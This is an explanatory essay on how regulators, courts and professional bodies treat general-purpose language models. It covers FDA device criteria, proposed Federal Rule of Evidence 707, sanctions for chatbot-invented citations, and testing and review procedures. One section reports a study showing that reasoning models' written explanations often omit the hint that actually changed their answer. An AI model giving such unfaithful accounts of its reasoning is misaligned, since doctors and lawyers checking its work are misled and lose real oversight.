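| Property | Specialized tool | Model in a public chatbot | Same model in a restricted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | IDx-DR: detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Usually none for the task at hand | Yes |
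| Fixed version | An outside firm locked IDx-DR before its trial | No, the provider can change it at any time | Yes, while the provider keeps the old model available |
| Known error rate for the task | IDx-DR: 87% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Only if someone has tested that task | Yes, for the tested task |
| Repeatable output | Burgess's tables: the same record always gives the same score | Often not | Partly |
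| Basis the professional can check | Drug-interaction alert: the drug's label | Sometimes, through cited sources | Sometimes, through cited sources |

Device law in both the United States and Europe starts from the maker's stated purpose. The FDA's 1987 draft policy exempted general-purpose articles. That exemption suits a spreadsheet, whose user has to supply the medical knowledge, but a language model can produce a diagnosis for a user who has no such knowledge. The federal committee on evidence rules has raised a related concern about "function creep", the use of a tool for something its makers did not intend. COMPAS drifted from corrections work into sentencing over several years, but a chatbot user can change the tool's function by typing a new prompt.

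Changing a tool after it has been tested undermines those tests. TrueAllele went through 25 version numbers, but a laboratory chose when to install a new one. A chatbot's provider can replace the model overnight, or change its hidden instructions and search tools, without renaming the product. A hospital can avoid this by running a model whose files it holds, or by paying for access to a dated version, though only until the provider retires that version.

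Error rates are harder to state for general-purpose models because there is no single task to measure. Researchers can test a sepsis alert by counting how often sepsis follows it. A language model writes text, so someone has to grade each answer, and the result depends on which questions the grader chose, how the user worded them and whether similar questions appeared in the model's training data. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the model was right far more often when its citations seemed to support its answer than when they did not. A single accuracy figure for dermatology would mislead a doctor in both cases, and it would not show how accurate the model is in cardiology.

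### One question, three answers

A language model writes its reply one word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. A different early pick can change everything after it, so the same question can get different answers.

A New York judge demonstrated this in *Matter of Weber*, an October 2024 case in the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court about the management of a family trust. An expert witness on damages had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his figures, but he could not recall what he had typed or say which sources the program had used. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

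The answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would rarely matter in a damages claim, but the judge held that the variation cast doubt on the program's reliability. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, which applies New York's test of general acceptance.

A tool can be reliable even if its results vary randomly. STRmix also works by random sampling, so two runs on the same DNA data give slightly different likelihood ratios. Courts have accepted this because laboratories can rerun the program and measure how much the ratio varies. Nobody had done that for Copilot on this calculation. Even after 100 identical answers to the same question, the chance of a different answer on the next try could be as high as about 3%.

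The expert's lack of a record was the more serious failure, because nobody could repeat his check without his question and the program's sources. Current models can do the calculation by writing and running a short script, which leaves code that anyone can inspect and rerun. Agreement among the three computers would not have proved the figure right, since a program can repeat the same mistake.

### The FDA's device test applied to a language model

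The criteria described earlier exclude decision support from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. A product might let a hospital doctor type a question about a patient and get an answer with references.

The first criterion excludes software that analyzes medical images or signals, so a product that accepts only typed text meets it. Many general-purpose models also accept images, so a doctor could upload a photograph of a rash or a heart tracing. A product whose maker promotes that use would not meet the criterion.

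The second criterion concerns the information a product bases its answers on. A product that retrieves current guidelines and cites one for each statement has a good case for meeting it. A product that answers from its model's training data resembles the FDA's example of a radiology summary that fails because nobody can trace its sources.

Under the third criterion, the software must support a professional's decision without dictating it. Software that lists possible diagnoses meets this criterion, but software that gives a single diagnosis does not, except in the cases where the FDA now declines to enforce its rules. The developer of an ordinary program can decide in advance whether it gives one answer or several, whereas a language model may do either, depending on how the doctor phrases the question. If patients can use the same product, their use does not meet the criterion, however the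 product answers doctors.

Independent review, the fourth criterion, is the hardest to satisfy. The FDA expects the developer to disclose the software's inputs, its testing and the variables that most influenced each recommendation. A language model's developer can supply the first two but has no dependable way to supply the third, for reasons the next part explains. A model that answers questions about emergencies also fails this criterion, because the doctor has no time to check the answer.

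The FDA classifies software by function, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions. The same chatbot can therefore be exempt when a doctor asks about a guideline and a regulated device when she asks whether a patient has sepsis. A company can manage this by blocking some kinds of question, which turns its product into a specialized tool.

The FDA has so far applied its existing categories, and its staff accept that software built on a language model may qualify for the exclusion. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI. A year later the committee discussed AI chatbots for mental health, a use for which the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. None of this applies when a doctor consults an ordinary chatbot that its maker does not market for medicine.

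### Explanations that may not give the real basis

A doctor can ask a language model why it recommended a drug and get a clear, plausible answer. But the model generates that answer the same way it generated the recommendation, and the answer may not describe how the model arrived at it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced the answer. They asked each question first plainly and then with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, a faithful account of the reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning did so in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Those models are now old and the hints were artificial, but the experiment still shows that a detailed explanation can omit what decided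 the answer.

Human explanations can be hard to check too. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said the COMPAS score had made no difference to the sentence, and nobody could verify that. But a lawyer can question human experts under oath, confront them with their earlier opinions and ask what would change their minds. A lawyer can also question a model, but its answers may differ each time and nobody is accountable for them.

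Citations are a better basis for review than explanations, because a source exists whether or not the model relied on it. But they help only if the doctor reads them critically. In the dermatology study, physicians often abandoned a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires judges to test the reliability of expert witnesses. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who only operated the software and cannot explain it. That person offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. A party may not need a witness, because Rule 902(13) lets it use a written certificate to show that output came from a computer system, though the certificate does not show that the output is correct.

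Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May 2026 that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool is doing an expert's work when investigators use it to find patterns or infer relationships in that copy. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule, said that a judge could now admit the tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 review.

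The committee decided against amending Rule 702, which covers experts of every kind and had just been revised in 2023. Instead, it drafted a new rule, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) quotes the draft's opening, which covers "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

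Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover faxes and emails, and the exemption for simple instruments was too vague. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence because lawyers would read it as permission to present AI output without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

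The sharper disagreement was over whether the problem exists yet. In the hearing papers from U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI conclusion without an expert. The Justice Department also called the problem a future one. But Owens said federal defenders already see such evidence, and the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association agreed, especially about criminal cases. Both accounts could be true, because most defendants plead guilty and a lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may not object, so the evidence can affect a case without producing a ruling.

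The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, prepared three new versions for its meeting on May 7, 2026. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a middle version. It ordinarily requires the party offering AI output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but it lets a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in "exceptional circumstances". The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It does not cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

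The accompanying draft note lists what a judge should consider. A general-purpose model does well on one item and badly on most of the others:

- **Whether the training data represent the people in the case.** Outsiders rarely know what a large language model's training data contain.
- **Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances.** This depends on the task, and a general benchmark will seldom be close enough.
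- **What records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.** In *Weber* the expert had not even kept his question.
- **Whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.** Here a public chatbot beats TrueAllele, which cost $60,000 when Chubbs's lawyers wanted to test it. Researchers with no tie to the maker can test a chatbot cheaply.
- **Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works.** A maker can describe the training in general terms but usually cannot say why the model gave one particular answer.

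The note adds that if nobody can explain a system's process, a judge should in most cases find it unproven. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain the system's training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is sensible, because the Alcotest rulings also gave test results more weight than a full understanding of the machine. Oddly, though, the note's questions about independent evaluators are more demanding than those the Third Circuit asked in *Anderson*, where an expert testified and outside review was optional.

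The redraft changed so much that the committee would have had to publish it again. Members chose instead to hear from technologists and trial lawyers that fall. The *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa, 2026) lists the proposals open for comment from August 14, which include Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. Bloomberg Law calculated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

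The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and opened with a panel on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that pass as real. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that a lawyer from OpenAI did not expect any scientific method of detecting AI images in the future, and that a manager from Meta said people cannot tell recent fakes from authentic material. The committee's separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), would first require a party who calls an item fake to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had faced such a challenge.

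Draft Rule 901(c) covers AI-generated evidence passed off as genuine, while draft Rule 707 covers acknowledged AI output that may be wrong. Neither has moved toward adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

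### Alternatives to the rule

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative told the committee that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the department's view that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. The American Bar Association also calls the new rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

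*Weber* gives this view some support because the judge assessed Copilot under a test from 1923. But an expert had used the program in *Weber* and could be cross-examined about it, so the case did not raise the problem that Rule 707 addresses. Judges who can ask for an expert may also choose not to. The risk falls mainly on criminal defendants, and the department that sees no need for the rule would have to comply with it in their cases.

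Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that the gap exists but would close it with the hearsay rule, which generally stops a witness from repeating in court what another person said outside it. According to the abstract of his article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Hearsay law would usually exclude the same conclusion if it came from a friend. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and letting the existing exceptions determine which are admissible.

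An advantage of Bellin's proposal is that every trial lawyer knows the hearsay rule, and it would exclude the ChatGPT testimony without a hearing on how ChatGPT works. The committee thinks the rule suits AI badly, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Another difficulty is that one exception to the rule admits records that a business makes routinely, unless something suggests they are untrustworthy. A company that logs an AI system's conclusions every day might use that exception to put those conclusions before a jury without showing how often they are wrong, which is the first thing Rule 707 would require it to prove.

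Some commenters wanted reliability standards for AI evidence that were separate from Rule 702. The committee answered that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had also drafted provisions on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes by early November and expected to release the text that month, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

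### Testing one task at a time

Most of these difficulties come more from how people use general-purpose models than from the models themselves. To test such a model, anyone can choose one task, fix the model version and the wording of the question, and count the errors, as researchers did with the Leeds abdominal pain program in 1971.

In the 2026 dermatology study, the physicians alone were right in about 521 of 736 decisions. The model was wrong in 48 of those and right in 171 that the physicians got wrong, so it was right in about 521 − 48 + 171 = 644 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians scored lower than that both alone and after seeing the model's answer. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors also did better with a language model's analysis than without it.

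Courts have accepted evidence with weaker records, such as the predictions of violence in *Barefoot* and the COMPAS scores in *Loomis*. The error rates for those predictions and for a language model's medical answers measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the model would predict violence or rearrest any better. But since courts accepted that evidence, it is hard to argue that a model with a measured error rate is unfit for court just because it is general-purpose.

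A direct comparison between a language model and a bail score has to use the same cases, as when researchers gave Llama 3 the facts behind the Dane County bail scores. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger, but the test would have to be repeated with them because strength on other tasks does not show how well a model would do on bail.

Testing a language model on written cases costs little compared with a clinical trial like the one for IDx-DR, but it takes many cases to establish a low error rate. Even 300 correct answers out of 300 show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate on such cases is below about 1%. Written cases may also overstate the model's accuracy in practice, as laboratory photographs did for IDx-DR. Each time the provider changes the model, the testing has to be repeated.

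If a company builds a general-purpose model into a product, states the product's purpose, tests it for that purpose and locks the version, the result is a specialized tool, and the older rules fit it fairly well. A doctor who asks a chatbot about one patient has no such test to consult unless someone in her hospital or specialty has run one.

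## What professionals must do when they rely on general-purpose models

If nobody has tested a chatbot on a task, the professional who uses it is the main safeguard against its mistakes. Since 2023, courts and professional bodies have required professionals to guard against these mistakes, usually by checking the output before acting on it. This duty is clearest for lawyers, because judges have repeatedly caught them citing cases that don't exist.

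### Invented citations, from *Mata* to *Johnson*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm for both the original mistake and the refusal to correct the record.

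By 2025 some judges thought such penalties were too light. *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerned five false citations in two routine motions. A partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support points he already believed and added them without checking. The colleague who signed and filed the motions reviewed those additions only for grammar and typing errors. The head of the group allowed his name on both motions without verifying anything.

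Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered them to disclose her ruling to others. She reasoned that fines have little effect when the client, here a state agency, keeps hiring the lawyer. The firm pointed out that genuine cases supported the same arguments. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and gave no credit for it, reasoning that a lighter sanction would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions.

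The existing rules cover this misconduct poorly. Rule 11, the federal rule against baseless filings, does not apply to discovery motions, and Alabama's candor rule covers only statements that a lawyer knows are false. Two of the three lawyers did not know that the citations came from ChatGPT. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power, which requires conduct equivalent to bad faith, and held that making no effort to check the citations was enough. Under that holding, lawyers who have never used a chatbot can be sanctioned for failing to check citations that a colleague got from one.

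She released the firm because it had acted reasonably. Since June 2023, it had required written permission to use such tools and full checks of their results. The policy protected the firm from sanctions but did not stop the citations from reaching the court. The firm later announced a new protocol requiring someone to confirm every citation before filing.

### How often it happens, and what courts punish

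Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 American ones, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data. It listed 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 in mid-May 2026, so it has grown by about five decisions a day this year. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Of the American total, 885 entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers.

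These figures are not an error rate. The database includes warnings and some cases where AI use was only alleged, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI were accurate or went unchallenged. The count can keep rising even as the tools improve, because more people use them.

Most penalties are still modest. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and that the median payment, where a court ordered one, was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. The lawyers' side had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported, which the judge called a cover-up.

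Honesty after an error is discovered often affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It told lawyers who find such an error to alert the court and their opponents at once and disclose its source.

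A high accuracy rate does not excuse a false citation. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations and who told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones. A sepsis alert that was right 90% of the time would be excellent, but courts tolerate no invented citations because a lawyer can look up every one.

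Lawyers still have the duty when they use products built for them. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit considered errors in a filing by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The products have changed since those tests, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions.

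Asking the model to correct itself does not count as checking either. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

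### The English ruling and the American opinion

The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) set out the English position in two cases heard together. In the first, a trainee barrister representing a man seeking emergency housing cited five cases that did not exist. One carried the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, the man's legal team dismissed the errors as cosmetic. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim filed legal research that his own client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge reading the papers.

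The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to anyone who relies on another person's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work. An earlier tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the risk by, for example, telling the tool not to answer when unsure, but the High Court did not think this helped materially.

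The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators but decided against contempt proceedings. Contempt requires that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, and the solicitor had been fooled. The barrister denied using AI. The court thought that either she had invented the cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, but it did not start contempt proceedings against her, partly because she was so junior and may have been poorly supervised. It also cleared a paralegal who had done only what her supervisors told her.

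The ruling places responsibility higher in the profession than *Johnson* does. English barristers had had official guidance on chatbots since January 2024, but the court concluded that it was not enough. The court said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures, and that judges will ask about those measures in future cases. A firm with an unread policy would be more exposed under this test than under Manasco's. Lee (2026) had counted 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by September 2026 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, so the ruling has not ended the problem.

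The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is not binding, but it interprets model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the tools they use well enough to judge their limits. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that may learn from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent prompting the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved. Managers must set clear policies on using these tools.

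Opinion 512 is more flexible about verification than *Ayinde*. The amount required "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts need not read every contract in full if she has checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

In this example, the lawyer validates the tool, as laboratories do with DNA software, instead of checking each output. The lawyer also decides how large the test should be. If 50 test summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

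Courts have mostly added requirements piecemeal. UNC Law Library reports that Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*.

### When the judge makes the mistake

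In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that both admitted their staff had used generative AI. The orders misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals then banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI and set up several levels of review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*.

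The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it had circulated interim guidance that July. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they independently verify its output, and reminds them that they are accountable for the work. It leaves each judge to consider whether to disclose AI use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, the courts declined to release the guidance, so a litigant could not check a judge's conduct against it. State systems vary. Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes a policy that New York's courts published in October 2025 for judges and staff.

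Judges and lawyers face different consequences. An appeals court can remove a judge from a case, but the parties generally cannot recover their costs from the judge. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction that Wingate had issued against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs, and gave the case to another judge. His orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case, according to Robinson (2026), *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity protected a judge even against an allegation of total reliance on AI.

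### Doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Payne (2024) points out in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that this applies even if a hospital supplied the tool. The report is not binding, but the federation represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors.

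According to the report, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following the recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record the reason and be prepared to defend it. Doctors should get a patient's consent before using AI in the patient's care, tell the patient how they used it, and check any medical record it drafted.

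Some of these duties are hard to carry out with a language model. Even when the method is too complex to follow, the federation expects a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its answer. The model's own explanation may leave out what decided the answer, so the doctor can honestly justify the treatment but not the model's reasoning. The federation also wants the doctor to record how they used the output, but Rashbaum, the defense lawyer, warned that mentioning a tool invites demands for documents. A doctor who may have to answer to a medical board has good reason to follow the federation.

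State legislatures have added narrower duties. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients to disclose this and say how to reach a human. No notice is needed if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it helps to write.

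These laws rely on notice, review or prohibition, but none requires anyone to count the errors that reviewers miss. California's exemption is based on the assumption that review makes a warning unnecessary. A doctor who approves 80 drafted messages at the end of a shift qualifies for it just as much as one who checks each message against the chart.

In January 2026 Utah announced an experiment without that safeguard. Under a state program that relaxes rules for AI pilots, the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If those 250 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for renewing a blood pressure pill that a doctor has already chosen, but much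 less so for a first prescription. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has since formed a group to study AI that works with little or no physician supervision, including in state programs like Utah's. Its 2024 position assumed that there would be a physician to hold responsible.

### Why a missed diagnosis is harder to trace

Anyone can show within minutes that a citation is false. Public databases list the real cases, a named lawyer signed the filing, and the opposing side gains by finding the error. Charlotin can count these incidents because the judge then publishes a decision.

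Suppose a doctor describes a patient's headache to a chatbot, which suggests migraine, and the patient turns out to have a bleed in the brain. The doctor may have left out a symptom or intended to send the patient home anyway, and the conversation may not have been saved. The answer may even have been reasonable, because migraine is a good first suggestion if only one in 100 patients with those symptoms has a bleed. Only a count across many similar patients can show whether the chatbot misses more bleeds than it should.

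A model may miss the best precedent, and checking the citations in a brief will not reveal the omission. It may also cite a real case for something the case did not decide. Courts seldom catch either error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who was told that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. Lawyers and judges also make such mistakes without AI. The *Ayinde* judgment appears to describe the *Mata* penalty as $5,000 for each lawyer and the firm, when it was one payment shared among them.

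False citations can get through if the opponent does not check them. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against someone who had no lawyer, and the court had to discover the fabrications itself. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports a case in which lawyers on both sides relied on AI.

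A duty to verify works well when there is an independent source to check against and checking takes less time than redoing the work. Citations meet both conditions, but a diagnosis often meets neither, because the doctor's only check is her own judgment, which the tool may already have swayed, as the studies of automation bias found. Rules that rest on verification alone will therefore catch the errors that are easiest to see, and the number of sanctions is a poor measure of the rest.

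### A procedure for using a general-purpose model

The history of the earlier tools suggests six steps for a hospital, law firm or court that wants to use a general-purpose model for routine work.

1. Define the task narrowly. "Summarize discharge notes for the patient's family doctor" is a task that someone can test, while "help clinicians" is not. The institution should also list the uses it does not allow.
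2. Test the model on local cases with known answers, and decide beforehand what counts as a serious error and how many are acceptable. IDx-DR's makers set targets before their trial.
3. Record the model version, the prompt, any documents the model retrieved, and the output. The expert in *Weber* had kept no such record. A new version needs a new test.
4. Decide what a person must check, against which source, and how long it should take. Someone should look up every citation and drug dose. For summaries, the reviewer needs the original record.
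5. Measure the errors that pass review, because complaints reveal only some of them.
6. Agree in a contract who pays for which errors. The developer might answer for a failure to meet its stated accuracy or for changing the model without notice, and the institution for poor testing or understaffed review.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write 10,000 summaries, and 2% contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy. If reviewers catch 70% of those 200 errors, 60 remain. The table shows how many would remain under other assumptions.

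| | Serious errors written | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% error rate, reviewers catch 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Better model (1%), reviewers still catch 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Better model (1%), reviewers catch 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2% error rate, second reviewer also catches 70% of what remains | 200 | 182 | 18 |

The third row shows how less effective review can cancel out an improvement in the model. Reviewers who find an error in one summary out of 100 may read less carefully than those who find one in 50, and the mistakes that a better model still makes may be harder to spot. The last row is optimistic because two reviewers tend to miss the same plausible mistakes.

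Review also takes a lot of time. Having one reader spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 summaries takes about 833 hours, or six hours for each error caught. A hospital may reasonably check only the items that could cause harm, such as drugs, doses and allergies, provided it has tested how many serious errors fall outside that list.

The hospital has to estimate both the serious error rate and the percentage of errors that reviewers catch. If it tests 500 summaries and finds 10 serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. At a 70% catch rate, between about 30 and 110 errors would remain. To measure the catch rate, the hospital can plant known errors in some summaries, count how many reviewers find, and remove the planted errors before anyone uses the summaries. If reviewers find 70 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80% for errors like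 the planted ones. The hospital can also have someone compare a random sample of approved summaries with the full records.

Whether 60 errors is acceptable depends on how many doctors would make if they wrote the summaries themselves. If they made serious errors in 1% of the 10,000 summaries, 100 would contain errors, and the model with review would be safer. To find out, the hospital has to test the doctors' summaries in the same way.

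### Should the professional bear sole responsibility?

One argument for leaving responsibility with the professional is that a client or patient then knows whom to hold to account, which was unclear in *Sampson*, and no one can avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The professional is also the only person who knows both the output and the patient or client, and can refuse to act on the output. Medical boards have a further reason to hold doctors responsible, since they have no power over software companies and would otherwise have nobody to discipline. The argument is very strong for citations, because a lawyer can find every invented case with a few minutes' work.

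The argument weakens when the professional cannot find the error in the time available. A hospital employee who reviews summaries usually did not choose the model, see its test results or decide how many summaries to review in an hour. In the example, the hospital could predict before the review began that 60 errors would remain. Blaming the reviewers for those errors would not reduce them, and it would leave the developer and the hospital, who control the error rate and the workload, with little reason to reduce them.

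The federation concedes part of this in its own report, which asks hospitals that select AI tools to train doctors, give them reports on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly. Medical boards, however, cannot enforce these requests against hospitals. *Ayinde* goes further by making leaders answer for whether their safeguards work. Europe's new product liability law will also keep developers liable for defects even when a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm.

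Sharing responsibility may also make reviewers less careful if they expect the hospital or the developer to pay. The professional should therefore remain fully responsible for any error that a careful colleague would have caught with the same records and time. The institution should be responsible for errors that its own tests predicted such a review would miss, and should be able to recover money from the developer when the model performs worse than promised. Without the records in steps two to five, a court would struggle to tell these errors apart and would probably blame the person who signed.
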